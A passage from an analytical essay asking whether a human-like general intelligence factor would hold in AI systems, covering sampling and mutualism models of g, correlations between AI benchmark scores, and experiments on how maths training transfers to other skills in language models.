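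Suppose there are 100 such processes, all equally variable, and a test score is the sum of 50 chosen at random. A second test uses its own random 50, and on average it shares 25 with the first. The correlation between the tests is the number of shared processes divided by the number in each test, which is 25/50, or 0.5. Real mental tests correlate at about this level. Chance makes the overlap slightly larger or smaller, so most pairs of tests would have correlations between 0.4 and 0.6.

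More generally, suppose two tests draw on fractions p₁ and p₂ of a pool of N processes. They share p₁p₂N processes on average, and the expected correlation is

$$r = \frac{p_1 p_2 N}{\sqrt{p_1 N \cdot p_2 N}} = \sqrt{p_1 p_2}$$

If vocabulary, arithmetic and pattern puzzles draw on 81, 64 and 36 per cent of the pool, vocabulary correlates with arithmetic at 0.72 and with pattern puzzles at 0.54, and arithmetic correlates with pattern puzzles at 0.48. One common factor with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 would produce the same correlations. Kovacs and Conway cite a mathematical demonstration that no statistical method can distinguish the two explanations.

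Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck objected that some pairs of tests don't correlate as their apparent overlap would suggest. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards seem similar but correlate only modestly, while some tests that seem unrelated correlate highly. Brain damage also sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest. If every test used processes scattered at random, damage should make people somewhat worse at everything.

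### Is the general factor an artefact?

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2007), in *g, a Statistical Myth*, used Thomson's idea to argue that the general factor is not evidence of a common cause. If all the tests in a set correlate positively, it follows mathematically that there is a dominant factor on which every test loads positively. Shalizi generated random positive correlations between five imaginary tests, with no underlying cause, and a single factor described 47 per cent of the variance on average, about as much as the general factor describes in people.

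He then simulated 1,000 people with 2,766 independent abilities and gave them 11 tests, each of which added up between 232 and 882 of those abilities. A single factor described 48 per cent of the variance, and the results passed a standard check of whether one factor was enough. (This run was on the high side. When he repeated the simulation 1,000 times, the average was 29 per cent.)

Shalizi's conclusion is narrower than his title suggests. He accepts that a common cause may exist and says only that these correlations aren't evidence for it. He also doesn't present Thomson's model as a realistic picture of thought. The model fits a single factor too well, because its imaginary tests passed a check for a single factor that real intelligence tests fail.

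The best reply to Thomson is Tredoux's argument that a process that can contribute to any test is already a piece of general ability, so Thomson has divided general intelligence into small parts, not eliminated it. Tredoux adds that the steps of a hard problem depend on one another, so something has to coordinate the parts, and an account of general intelligence would have to include that coordination.

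*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites a study in which the general factors from different sets of tests correlated at more than 0.95. This also counts against part of Shalizi's case, his claim that another set of tests would yield a different general factor and that the two would agree only by luck. It doesn't refute Thomson, because two large and varied sets of tests would each cover most of the same pool of processes.

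A LessWrong post, also called *g, a statistical myth*, defends Shalizi against an uncharitable critic. It also says he would be more convincing if he offered a believable theory of thought that fits the data and contains nothing like g. Mutualism and process overlap theory are two attempts at such a theory.

### Abilities that help one another

A better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies for solving problems, and better strategies let the child use that memory more efficiently. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, show that help of this kind, which they call mutualism, is enough to produce a general factor. Their equation for the growth of an ability i is

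$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{M_{ij}\, x_j x_i}{K_i}$$

Here xᵢ is the level of the ability, aᵢ sets how fast it grows, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach on its own. The number Mᵢⱼ says how much ability j helps ability i. Without the sum on the right, the ability would rise along an S-shaped curve and level off at Kᵢ. The sum adds extra growth for every other ability that helps. Growth stops when

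$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\, x_j$$

In the main simulation, each of 1,000 imaginary people has 16 abilities, whose limits average 3 and vary independently. Every M is 0.05. An average person's abilities end up at 12, with 3 coming from the ability's own limit and 9 from the other 15 abilities (15 × 0.05 × 12). Someone with a few high limits does better at everything, because those abilities raise the others. The abilities correlate at about 0.5 and a single factor fits them well, although the model contains no common cause.

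If every M were 1/15 or more, the abilities would grow without limit. Van der Maas and colleagues treat this as unrealistic and avoid it in their simulations. Such growth closely resembles the version of Chalmers's argument in which design capacity and other abilities amplify each other, so that all of them would explode.

The model also fits the finding that test results in the first three years of life barely predict scores at 18. Early scores in the model depend mostly on where the abilities start and how fast they grow, and neither affects the level they finally reach. This would be true even if the abilities didn't help one another, so it isn't evidence for mutualism in particular. The model also predicts that the general factor should strengthen during childhood, because the abilities start out uncorrelated and need time to influence one another. This is a better test of mutualism,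 and *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) looked for the increase in test results from 5,200 people aged 2½ to 90. The general factor strengthened only slightly up to about age 10, and differences in the number of tests at each age may explain much or all of that increase. The study reports important limitations, so this is only moderate evidence against mutualism.

### A shared bottleneck

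In Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory, many kinds of tests draw on executive processes, such as holding on to a goal, ignoring distractions and suppressing a tempting answer. Each test also draws on more specialised processes, and no single process is necessary for every test. Kovacs and Conway illustrate executive processes with a question that asks which number comes next in the series 2, 4, 8, if the choices are 9, 12, 14 and 20. Most people think of 16 and have to put it out of their minds before they can see that the gaps could be 2, 4 and 6, which gives 14.

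In Thomson's model, the contributions of different mental processes add up, so strength in one makes up for weakness in another. In process overlap theory, a person has to pass the executive and specialised parts of a question separately, so the chances of passing each part are multiplied. Someone with a 40 per cent chance on the executive part and a 95 per cent chance on the verbal part will answer correctly 38 per cent of the time. Perfect verbal skill would raise this only to 40 per cent. Differences in specialised abilities therefore affect scores less when executive processes are weak, which would explain why tests correlate more strongly in groups with low scores.

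An experiment described in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* fits the theory. People did worse on a reasoning test when a second task occupied their executive processes, but not when it occupied only their memory for words or images. However, Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) admit in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* that the theory doesn't specify which executive processes matter or how they are related. That makes it hard to look for the same processes in a machine.

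Kovacs and Conway also explain why an ability can be essential to a task yet barely correlate with scores on it. Some puzzles can only be solved by someone who can tell coloured shapes apart. Among people with normal sight, colour vision explains almost none of the differences in scores on these puzzles, because everyone can see the colours. In a group with impaired colour vision, it could explain a large part of the differences. An AI system might likewise lack something that every person has, and we could not predict this from correlations among people.

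### Other species and uneven minds

Abilities also correlate across primate species, which suggests that schooling alone does not explain why they correlate in humans. *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence* (Reader, Hager and Laland, 2011) compiled reports of innovation, social learning, tool use, deception and extracting hidden food in 62 primate species. Species that did more of one generally did more of the others, even after corrections for factors such as how much researchers had studied each species. A score combining these behaviours also correlated with brain size and with learning performance in captivity. High scores seem to have evolved independently at least four times.

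These separate lines of descent resemble successive generations of AI more closely than differences between people do. But a wild primate needs to find food, avoid rivals and learn from its group, so natural selection may have improved several abilities at once without any of them improving the others. All primates also share a basic brain design, so even this comparison covers only a narrow range of possible minds.

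In *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017), Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik reviewed studies of differences between animals of the same species. They found the results for rodents and primates consistent with general intelligence, but warned that a general factor in test scores still needs independent validation, especially in primates. Some commentators were more sceptical, including Shuker, Barrett and colleagues, who titled their reply "General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution".

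Damaging part of an animal's brain tests the mechanism more directly. In a commentary on Kovacs and Conway, Haier and Jung describe a study in which researchers trained rats on several tasks and then damaged different parts of their brains. Damage in some places harmed performance on particular tasks and damage in others harmed it on many, which suggests that rats have both specialised and widely shared processes.

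In people, damage to one part of the brain can impair spatial ability and leave verbal ability intact, and damage elsewhere can do the reverse. Some developmental disorders have similar effects, such as Williams syndrome, a genetic condition in which people often speak fluently but have great difficulty copying a simple pattern. Kovacs and Conway argue that if one general ability handled both verbal and spatial tasks, a person could not lose the capacity for only one. These cases are good evidence against a single general-purpose organ in the brain, but weaker evidence against a common cause such as the speed of nerve cells, because local damage could destroy one ability without changing that speed elsewhere.

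Savants have one outstanding ability alongside serious difficulties in other areas. In *The Mind of a Savant* (1995), Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli describe a man who has some command of more than 15 languages but can't look after himself. Such people are too rare to affect the correlation across a population, but they show that someone can have an exceptional ability without the abilities that usually accompany it. Chess programs are more extreme, since they play far better than any human and can do nothing else. Savants' skills are usually fairly self-contained, such as music, drawing or working out the day of the week for any date. Designing AI takes many different skills, so a savant at it would be much more surprising.

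### What would survive in machines

Suppose a developer wants only a better AI researcher. Common causes, overlapping samples and mutualism can all produce a correlation of about 0.5 between abilities, but they imply very different effects on other abilities when the developer improves one. The table shows how many standard deviations a second ability gains when the first rises by one. I calculated the figures from the simple versions of the models, in which all abilities are alike.

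| Mechanism | What the developer improves | Gain in the second ability |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | The common cause itself | 1.0 |
| Common cause | Only the part peculiar to the first ability | 0 |
| Overlapping samples | Every process the first ability uses, equally | 0.5 |
| Overlapping samples | Only processes the second ability doesn't use | 0 |
| Mutualism | The first ability's own limit, K | 0.17 |

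The mutualism figure is well below the correlation because the developer changes only one limit, while people in the simulation differ in all 16, and each of these differences affects every ability.

**Computing power, data and architecture** are the obvious candidates for a common cause in AI. Ilić and Gignac found that larger models tend to score higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns, and suggested that models may share an efficiency in processing information. Krakauer distinguishes two possible causes of the correlation: a shared architecture and way of learning, or training on much the same text.

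When a developer specialises a system, a better learning method should still raise its other abilities, because the method can help it learn almost anything it has material to learn from. Replacing general text with code and AI papers removes that material. Extra computing power helps other abilities only if the developer uses some of it on them, and the developer can use all of it on one skill. Good nutrition is different because a child can't direct its benefit to arithmetic alone.

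Abilities may correlate because they share sub-skills. An AI researcher has to read papers, find errors, design fair comparisons and interpret noisy results. Because a medical researcher needs all of these skills too, much of the correlation between skill at AI research and skill at medical research should carry over to machines. Less of the correlation with diplomacy should carry over, because diplomacy shares fewer sub-skills with AI research.

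Even a large overlap in sub-skills may leave a ceiling on performance. Suppose a medical project succeeds only if a system gets ten sub-skills right, and it gets each one right 80 per cent of the time. The project then succeeds 11 per cent of the time. If training on AI research raises eight of the sub-skills to 99 per cent, the success rate rises to 59 per cent. Further progress on those eight cannot raise it above 64 per cent, because the system gets both of the other two right only 64 per cent of the time. Loose tracking, which Chalmers's argument requires, would therefore fail unless someone improved the remaining two.

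**Learning that helps other learning.** In the mutualism simulation, raising the limit on one ability tenfold, from 3 to 30, increases that ability from 12 to about 43 and each of the others from 12 to about 17. If the developer kept raising the limit, the others would keep rising but fall further behind, so they would track the first ability only loosely. These figures depend on an M of 0.05, which was chosen to simulate human abilities. The value for machines could be higher, lower or even negative.

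The equation also multiplies an ability's growth by its current level, so an ability that starts at zero never grows, however strong the others are. If machines work the same way, a system trained only on AI research from the start would gain no diplomatic skill, but one that specialised after broad training might gain some.

Many demanding jobs require a system to keep to a goal for hours, notice its own mistakes and ignore irrelevant information. AI research requires all three, so even a developer who cares only about AI research has a strong reason to improve these skills. If a lack of them is what limits current systems, improving them would also help with many other kinds of long task.

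The correlation between abilities might then fall even as they all improved. Once every model can keep to a goal, that ability no longer explains differences in their scores. Krakauer finds signs that the general factor weakened after reasoning models appeared, though his latest period includes only four models. He interprets this as specialisation, but removing a shared bottleneck could have a similar effect.

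**Developers who improve everything.** Companies want to sell models that can write, program and answer scientific questions, and they optimise them for the same well-known benchmarks. Abilities could therefore correlate strongly across models even if they shared no mechanism. Shalizi similarly argues that three completely separate skills would still correlate across people if nutrition, disease and schooling affected them all. This part of the correlation would disappear if a developer stopped working on skills other than building AI, so correlations among today's general-purpose models probably overstate how closely abilities would correlate in models developed that way.

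## Benchmark scores compared across AI models

Companies and researchers score AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks much like mental tests. We can treat each model as a test-taker and calculate correlations and general factors as in studies of people. The correlations are very high. But models differ in age, size and budget far more than people do, and these differences alone could produce much of the correlation.

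### A stronger positive manifold than in people

Ilić and Gignac downloaded scores in March 2024 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They started with 3,862 models and had 591 after removing near-copies. The 12 tests covered arithmetic, mathematics, common sense, reading, history and several kinds of factual knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and the general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance. In people, the average correlation is usually 0.5 or lower, and the general factor usually accounts for half of the variance or less.

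Better measurement explains part of the difference. Models don't get tired, so a benchmark can have thousands of questions. The median reliability of the 12 tests was 0.97, whereas Ilić and Gignac think the reliability of human tests is probably 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. Dividing each average correlation by the typical reliability gives a rough estimate of the correlation with perfectly reliable tests. The estimates are about 0.6 for people and 0.75 for models, which makes the gap roughly half as large.

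The names of benchmarks are evidently a poor guide to how closely their scores correlate. The highest individual correlation, 0.99, is between questions on law, ethics and philosophy and a mixture that includes marketing and computer security. The lowest, 0.35, is between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics test, though chance had more influence on those scores because the sets had only 51 and 41 questions.

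Newer studies find a similar pattern. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance, which implies an average correlation of about 0.75 between benchmarks.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated rank correlations, which compare the order of models on two benchmarks and ignore the size of the gaps between their scores. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, across either 17 or 15 benchmarks (Epoch's page gives both numbers). Some pairs may have had as few as five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more by chance about one time in nine, so the median is much more informative than the figure for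 any one pair.

### Models of different ages and sizes

A model from 2025 will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test, so any two benchmarks that include both models will tend to correlate, whatever they measure. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizon, whose scores run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its scores could correlate less with those on other benchmarks.

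We can estimate the size of this effect from figures Krakauer reports for 19 models. A straight-line trend over time accounts for 47 per cent of the variation in scores on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 72 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Even if nothing else linked the two sets of scores, they would correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72), or 0.58, because both rise over time.

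Larger models also tended to score higher on the general factor. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between this factor and a model's number of parameters, the values it learns in training.

Three researchers have tried to remove these influences. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) subtracted the part of each score predictable from a model's size, using a large sample of models and 19 reasoning and language tasks. Krakauer did the same for release date, as did Zhu (2026) in *One Capability or Many?*, which used scores from July 2026 on 12 benchmarks. Zhu's data include 421 model configurations (one model at two reasoning settings counts as two), but the main results come from the 96 that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

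| Study | Influence removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | Size | Average correlation between tasks | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer, five benchmarks | Release date | First component's share of all variance | 90% | 77% |
| Krakauer, four benchmarks | Release date | First component's share of all variance | 93% | 81% |
| Zhu, 96 configurations | Release date | First factor's share of the variance that three factors explain | 74.5% | 59.6% |
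| Zhu, 89 distinct models | Release date | First factor's share of the variance that three factors explain | 90.2% | 66.1% |

The first component is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, and it is usually close to the general factor. The three measures differ, so only figures in the same row of the table are comparable.

Every figure falls but remains substantial. In Krakauer's five-benchmark data, all ten correlations stay positive after he removes the time trend, with an average of 0.71. Kearns's figure of 0.48 is about average for human mental tests, although the correlations between a few pairs of tasks become slightly negative. The fall in Zhu's 96 configurations is uncertain, because the 95 per cent interval runs from a 5.3-point rise to a 32.7-point fall.

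Only Zhu adjusts for date and computing power together, using 58 models whose training compute is known. The first factor's share of the variance fell by 9.3 points, compared with 16.5 points when Zhu adjusted the same models for date alone. Adjusting for a second influence can make the drop smaller, because the first factor's share can rise even while the total variance shrinks. Also, 58 models are too few to measure such differences well.

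Newer models really are better, so the correlation that remains after removing the effect of date isn't the "true" one. Which figure matters depends on how AI systems would improve their successors. If they use more computing power and better general methods, as developers have done, the unadjusted trend is a reasonable guide and most abilities will rise together. If they specialise their successors in AI design, the adjusted figures are more relevant, because they show whether a model that is unusually good at one thing *for its date* is also unusually good at others. But they show this only for models whose developers mostly wanted them to be good at everything, and they don't correct for the money and talent that help some companies on every benchmark.

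### Overlapping content and training for the test

Benchmarks could also correlate because their contents overlap. Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and found a median correlation of 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. (One paragraph of Epoch AI's page swaps these two figures.) If overlap were the main reason, the gap should be much wider. But nearly all these benchmarks consist of tasks that a model can do on a computer and that are quick to score. They don't test diplomacy, for example, and its correlation with coding could be well below 0.68.

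Developers also know which benchmarks their customers look at, and train their models accordingly. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations of the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but an intelligence explosion would go differently. In the deep world, an AI that became better at designing AI would also become a better doctor without anyone intending it, whereas in the contingent world it would need separate medical training.

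The essay examines the variation in scores that the general component does not explain. It uses benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimates missing scores from those of similar models. The first component explains about half the variance, less than in the other studies, perhaps because these benchmarks are more varied and include video, computer use and games. The second component is barely larger than random data would produce. It is high for models that are good at office and computer tasks, and low for models that are good at interpreting video and at very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest are all from OpenAI.

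Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. The essay treats this as weak evidence for the contingent world. I think that is right, because the second component contains, by construction, only what the first one misses. If Anthropic's work on agents also raised scores on every other benchmark, that benefit would show up in the first component, and we couldn't see where it came from.

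A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for. If scores on it still correlated strongly with the general component, that would be evidence for the deep world. But outsiders can't tell which tasks are unusual for the models, because they don't know what the training data contained.

### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that AI models' scores on different benchmarks have become less closely correlated. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, and compared three recent periods using the four benchmarks with the best coverage, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and writing short programs. The first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent among seven models from April to September 2024, and 64 per cent among four later models.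 He attributes the decline to companies first taking the same approach, with larger models and more data, and then beginning to specialise.

Several of the paper's numbers don't agree with one another:

- The text reports 28 positive correlations among six benchmarks, but six benchmarks make only 15 pairs. The 28 belong to a different set of eight, in which the lowest correlation is 0.42. In the set of six, which the paper shows in a figure, programming and a harder test of general knowledge correlate at only 0.04.
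- The paper says that 42 per cent of the score table is filled. It also says that 246 of 546 cells are filled, which is 45 per cent.
- For the last period, the first component has 64 per cent of the variance, and the figure given for the second works out at 47 per cent, which makes 111 per cent in total. The cause seems to be a slip in scaling that inflates the second figure by a third when there are four models. Correcting it gives 35 per cent.

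None of these slips changes the 64 per cent. The small sample is a much bigger problem. With only four models, four unrelated benchmarks would by chance give a first component of around 60 per cent on average. The correlations in this last period average 0.43, and the 95 per cent interval for a single correlation of that size among four models runs from about −0.9 to 0.98. The period therefore provides almost no evidence of how closely the benchmark scores are related.

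In the earlier fall, the share of variance explained by the first component dropped from 92 to 77 per cent, on a slightly different set of five benchmarks. This result rests on seven or eight models per period, which is better but still very few. Krakauer says that release dates can't explain the fall, because models hardly improve within a six-month period. But the first of the two periods lasted 13 months, so its models probably differed more in ability. If so, the narrower range of ability in the second period would by itself lower the correlations. Correlations also fall when benchmarks become too easy, and Zhu cites a study by Akhtar and colleagues in which nearly half of 60 benchmarks had become too easy. The general factor may well have weakened during 2024, but these data don't establish it. Krakauer calls results from such small samples provisional.

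He also reports that abilities trade off against one another once the general factor is removed, for example knowledge against programming. This would count against the idea that better AI designers will be better at other things. When he subtracted the first component from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24.

But the subtraction itself produces most of this result. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so what remains of each model's five standardised scores must add up to about zero. A model that is above zero on one benchmark has to be below it on another. With *k* benchmarks of equal weight and equal remaining variance, the average correlation that remains is

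$$-\frac{1}{k-1}$$

which is −0.25 for five benchmarks, whatever the models are like. The correlations that Krakauer found after removing the time trend are a better guide. They range from 0.47 to 0.90 and show no trade-off.

### One dimension or several?

Researchers disagree about whether one number is enough to describe a model's abilities. To decide how many factors to keep, they often use parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than random data of the same shape would usually produce. In Zhu's data, the first factor has a size of 9.53 against a random level of 1.79, and the second has a size of 0.91 against a random level of 1.57, so only the first qualifies. Haznitrama and colleagues also found a single factor.

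Other studies find more than one factor. Ilić and Gignac's parallel analysis also suggested a single factor, but a one-factor model fitted their data badly, so they added a second factor for knowledge and reading. Kearns found five factors, or six after removing the effect of model size. Zhu reports that Burnell and colleagues found three and Maimon and colleagues found eight. These studies used different models, tasks and rules for keeping factors, so comparing their counts can't establish how many factors there are.

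Four of the 12 benchmarks imitate paid work, such as professional assignments or jobs that require a series of computer commands. Zhu also tried to predict scores on each of these four from the other 11 benchmarks. A model's release date and size alone explained 46 per cent of the variation. The average of the other 11 scores explained 77 per cent, and a profile based on three factors explained 81 per cent. The profile's small advantage was statistically reliable with the prediction methods that worked best, but the average did better with methods based on decision trees.

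I think both sides are partly right. Models have strengths and weaknesses that a single number misses, but these are small compared with the differences in overall level, and 96 configurations are too few for parallel analysis to detect them. The pattern resembles "level" and "tilt" in the gifted children, though level varies far more among AI models.

### Uneven profiles

The best-known single number is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings, by giving every model *m* a capability C and every benchmark *b* a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

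$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If its capability is 0.5 higher and the slope is 2, it should score 73 per cent.

This formula predicts that a model with a higher C will beat a model with a lower one on every benchmark, so it can't account for models that specialise. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't capture everything and say they chose it for simplicity. The predictions are still fairly good. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, they explain 81 per cent of the variation on average.

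The prediction errors show where models are uneven. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, while several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and at least one did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that the two companies aim for different things.

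Some gaps are larger, especially on tasks that people find easy. Haznitrama and colleagues tested up to ten models on Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes and which psychologists regard as a standard test of fluid reasoning. Scores on the picture version correlated at 0.09 with the models' average on 11 ordinary benchmarks. With ten models, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so the true correlation could be substantial. Scores that combined the matrices with tests of spatial memory and mental flexibility correlated with the ordinary benchmarks at 0.86.

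The models also tended to do better on text puzzles than on picture puzzles, while people did the reverse. People solved about 81 per cent of the picture puzzles in an earlier study, but two groups of nine people solved 43 and 44 per cent of the text versions. The puzzles weren't identical, so the size of the gap means little. The difference between models and people still fits Kovacs and Conway's point about colour vision, since nearly everyone can interpret simple pictures but some of these models can't reliably.

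### Skill at AI research

Chalmers's argument depends on a correlation between skill at building AI and quite different abilities. Most of these studies don't test AI research, but several test programming. After Krakauer removed the time trend, scores for writing short programs correlated at 0.90 with school arithmetic and at 0.76 to 0.79 with general knowledge. These correlations are strong, but writing short programs is only a small part of AI research, and the sample was again 19 models.

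Epoch AI's component analysis includes a test closer to building AI, WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual datasets. WeirdML's weight in the first component is 0.26, compared with 0.30 for graduate-level science questions, 0.27 for a set of common-sense trick questions and 0.19 for the hardest mathematics. This kind of machine-learning work therefore seems to go with general capability about as closely as the other tests do.

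METR's time horizon is also relevant, because many of its tasks come from software engineering and machine learning. Ho and colleagues used their capability scores to predict the logarithm of each model's time horizon. They fitted a straight line to about 60 per cent of the models, tested it on the rest and reported an R² of 0.85, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.92. Individual benchmarks usually predicted the horizon less well, with a median R² of 0.62. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning that its predictions were worse than simply guessing the average, even though it tests software engineering. (There were few models to compare, so this may be an accident.)

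The figure of 0.85 doesn't show how closely technical work and general capability are linked among models released at the same time. The capabilities of the leading models and the logarithm of the time horizon have both risen in roughly a straight line over time, so release date would also have predicted the horizon quite well. The capability score also includes many coding benchmarks, so the two measures overlap. These problems don't mean that the link is weak.

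Abilities that correlate strongly have improved at very different speeds. In Krakauer's trend lines, scores rise by 34 percentage points a year for competition mathematics and by 9 for general knowledge, partly because the tests had different amounts of room left for improvement.

A cleaner comparison would test models that different companies released within a few months of one another, using both AI research and unrelated tasks such as negotiation or medical judgement. However, there are few such models. If the correlation among ten of them were 0.5, the 95 per cent interval would run from about −0.19 to 0.86. With 100 models it would narrow to between 0.34 and 0.63, but the industry produces far fewer than 100 independently designed leading models in half a year.

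## Experiments that train or modify AI systems

In one kind of experiment, researchers train a single model on one ability and retest its other abilities, so differences between models in size, age and budget can't explain the result. In a second kind, a program built around a language model rewrites its own code, and researchers check whether the program gets better at its tasks, at rewriting itself, or at both.

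### Two ways to teach a model maths

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining that produces a base model. They then train it further, mostly in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model worked answers, often written by a stronger model, and adjust it to make those words more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program checks them. If the model gets four of 16 attempts at a problem right, the training makes what it wrote in those four more likely and what it wrote in the other 12 less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, it learns nothing from that problem.

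In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) used both methods to train the same base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same maths problems. For the supervised version, a larger Qwen model wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept only those with the right final answer. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Test | Base model | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
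|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Common sense (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
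| Spotting invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning and supervised training both nearly doubled the maths score. The other eight scores all rose after reinforcement learning, but six of them fell after supervised training. Huan and colleagues found a similar contrast among more than 20 models that other people had trained, although those models also differed in other ways.

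Their summary measure of transfer makes the gains look larger than they are. It divides the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in maths, and for the four reasoning tests outside maths it gives the reinforcement-trained model about 80 per cent. But on the planning test the score went from 10.7 to 65.4, a relative gain of over 500 per cent, which swamps the rest. Without that test the figure would be about 15 per cent. (The paper also prints the model's average on those four tests as 60.0, when the scores average 51.0.)

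One simple explanation for why supervised training does so much damage is that it makes a model copy someone else's way of writing, whereas reinforcement learning selects among things the model already writes. Huan and colleagues point out that supervised training also changes the model's internal states and choice of words more than reinforcement learning does. On maths problems, their measure of internal change was 19.2 after supervised training and 8.5 after reinforcement learning. On the last four tests in the table, however, it was almost the same, 38.2 and 36.9, even though scores there fell by about 25 points on average after supervised training and rose by about 8 after reinforcement learning. The amount of internal change therefore can't explain that difference in scores.

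### Repeating the experiment

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the experiment on the same base model, using maths problems from Huan's collection. They also trained Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google. The next table shows the change in each score, in percentage points, after reinforcement learning on maths alone.

| Test | Huan, Qwen | Cheng, Qwen | Cheng, Gemma |
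|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (average of three shared tests) | +32.9 | +14.0 | +3.0 |
| Graduate-level science | +15.1 | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| Programming | +10.9 | +5.9 | +0.3 |
| Planning | +54.7 | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| Medical questions | +2.6 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| Questions in conversation | +18.2 | +41.8 | +26.3 |
| Common sense | +6.3 | +13.5 | −8.4 |
| Following instructions | +0.8 | −6.6 | −1.2 |
| Spotting invented facts | +5.0 | −6.7 | −1.0 |

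Testing methods can distort all such figures, as the planning scores show. Before any training, the same base model scored 10.7 on the planning test in Huan's experiment and 54.3 in Cheng's, so the gap must come from how the researchers asked the questions or marked the answers. Most of Huan's 55-point gain in planning therefore probably came from the model learning to answer in a form that the marking program accepted. The large gains in conversation look suspicious for the same reason. A base model that can solve three-quarters of a set of competition problems can surely answer questions about a short passage, yet Qwen started at about 10 per cent.

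The two experiments agree better on science and programming. In both, for every 10 points that Qwen gained in maths, it gained between 3 and 5 points in each of these subjects. It gained less than one point on medical questions, which depend more on knowing facts. Percentage points on different tests aren't strictly comparable, but the maths training did improve other skills, by more than most of what psychologists have found when they train people. The effect gets smaller as the subject gets further from maths.

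Following instructions and spotting invented facts each improved in one experiment and worsened in the other. Cheng and colleagues also found that Qwen's scores on two tests of refusing harmful requests fell by about 8 points each. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) similarly reports that reinforcement learning on maths preserved other abilities better than supervised training did but improved them only a little.

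Gemma's scores fell on most of the other tests, but its maths had hardly improved, so it is weak evidence of what a large gain in maths would do.

Supervised training was again the more harmful method. Gemma got worse on all 14 tests outside maths, while Qwen improved on some and scored far lower on others. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the worked solutions suited Qwen better because another Qwen model had written them. If so, an AI system that trains its successor on its own solutions may do less damage when the two are closely related. Some of the large drops probably also happened because the models answered in the wrong format. Both models scored exactly 0.0 on a set of science questions after supervised training, and they are unlikely to have lost all their knowledge of science.

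### Some subjects gain from everything

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate copy of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on 5,000 problems in each of four subjects (maths, science, logic and puzzles), then tested every copy on all four. The logic problems are about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the puzzles are of 36 other types. Each row of the table shows one copy's gains in percentage points.

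| Trained on | Maths | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
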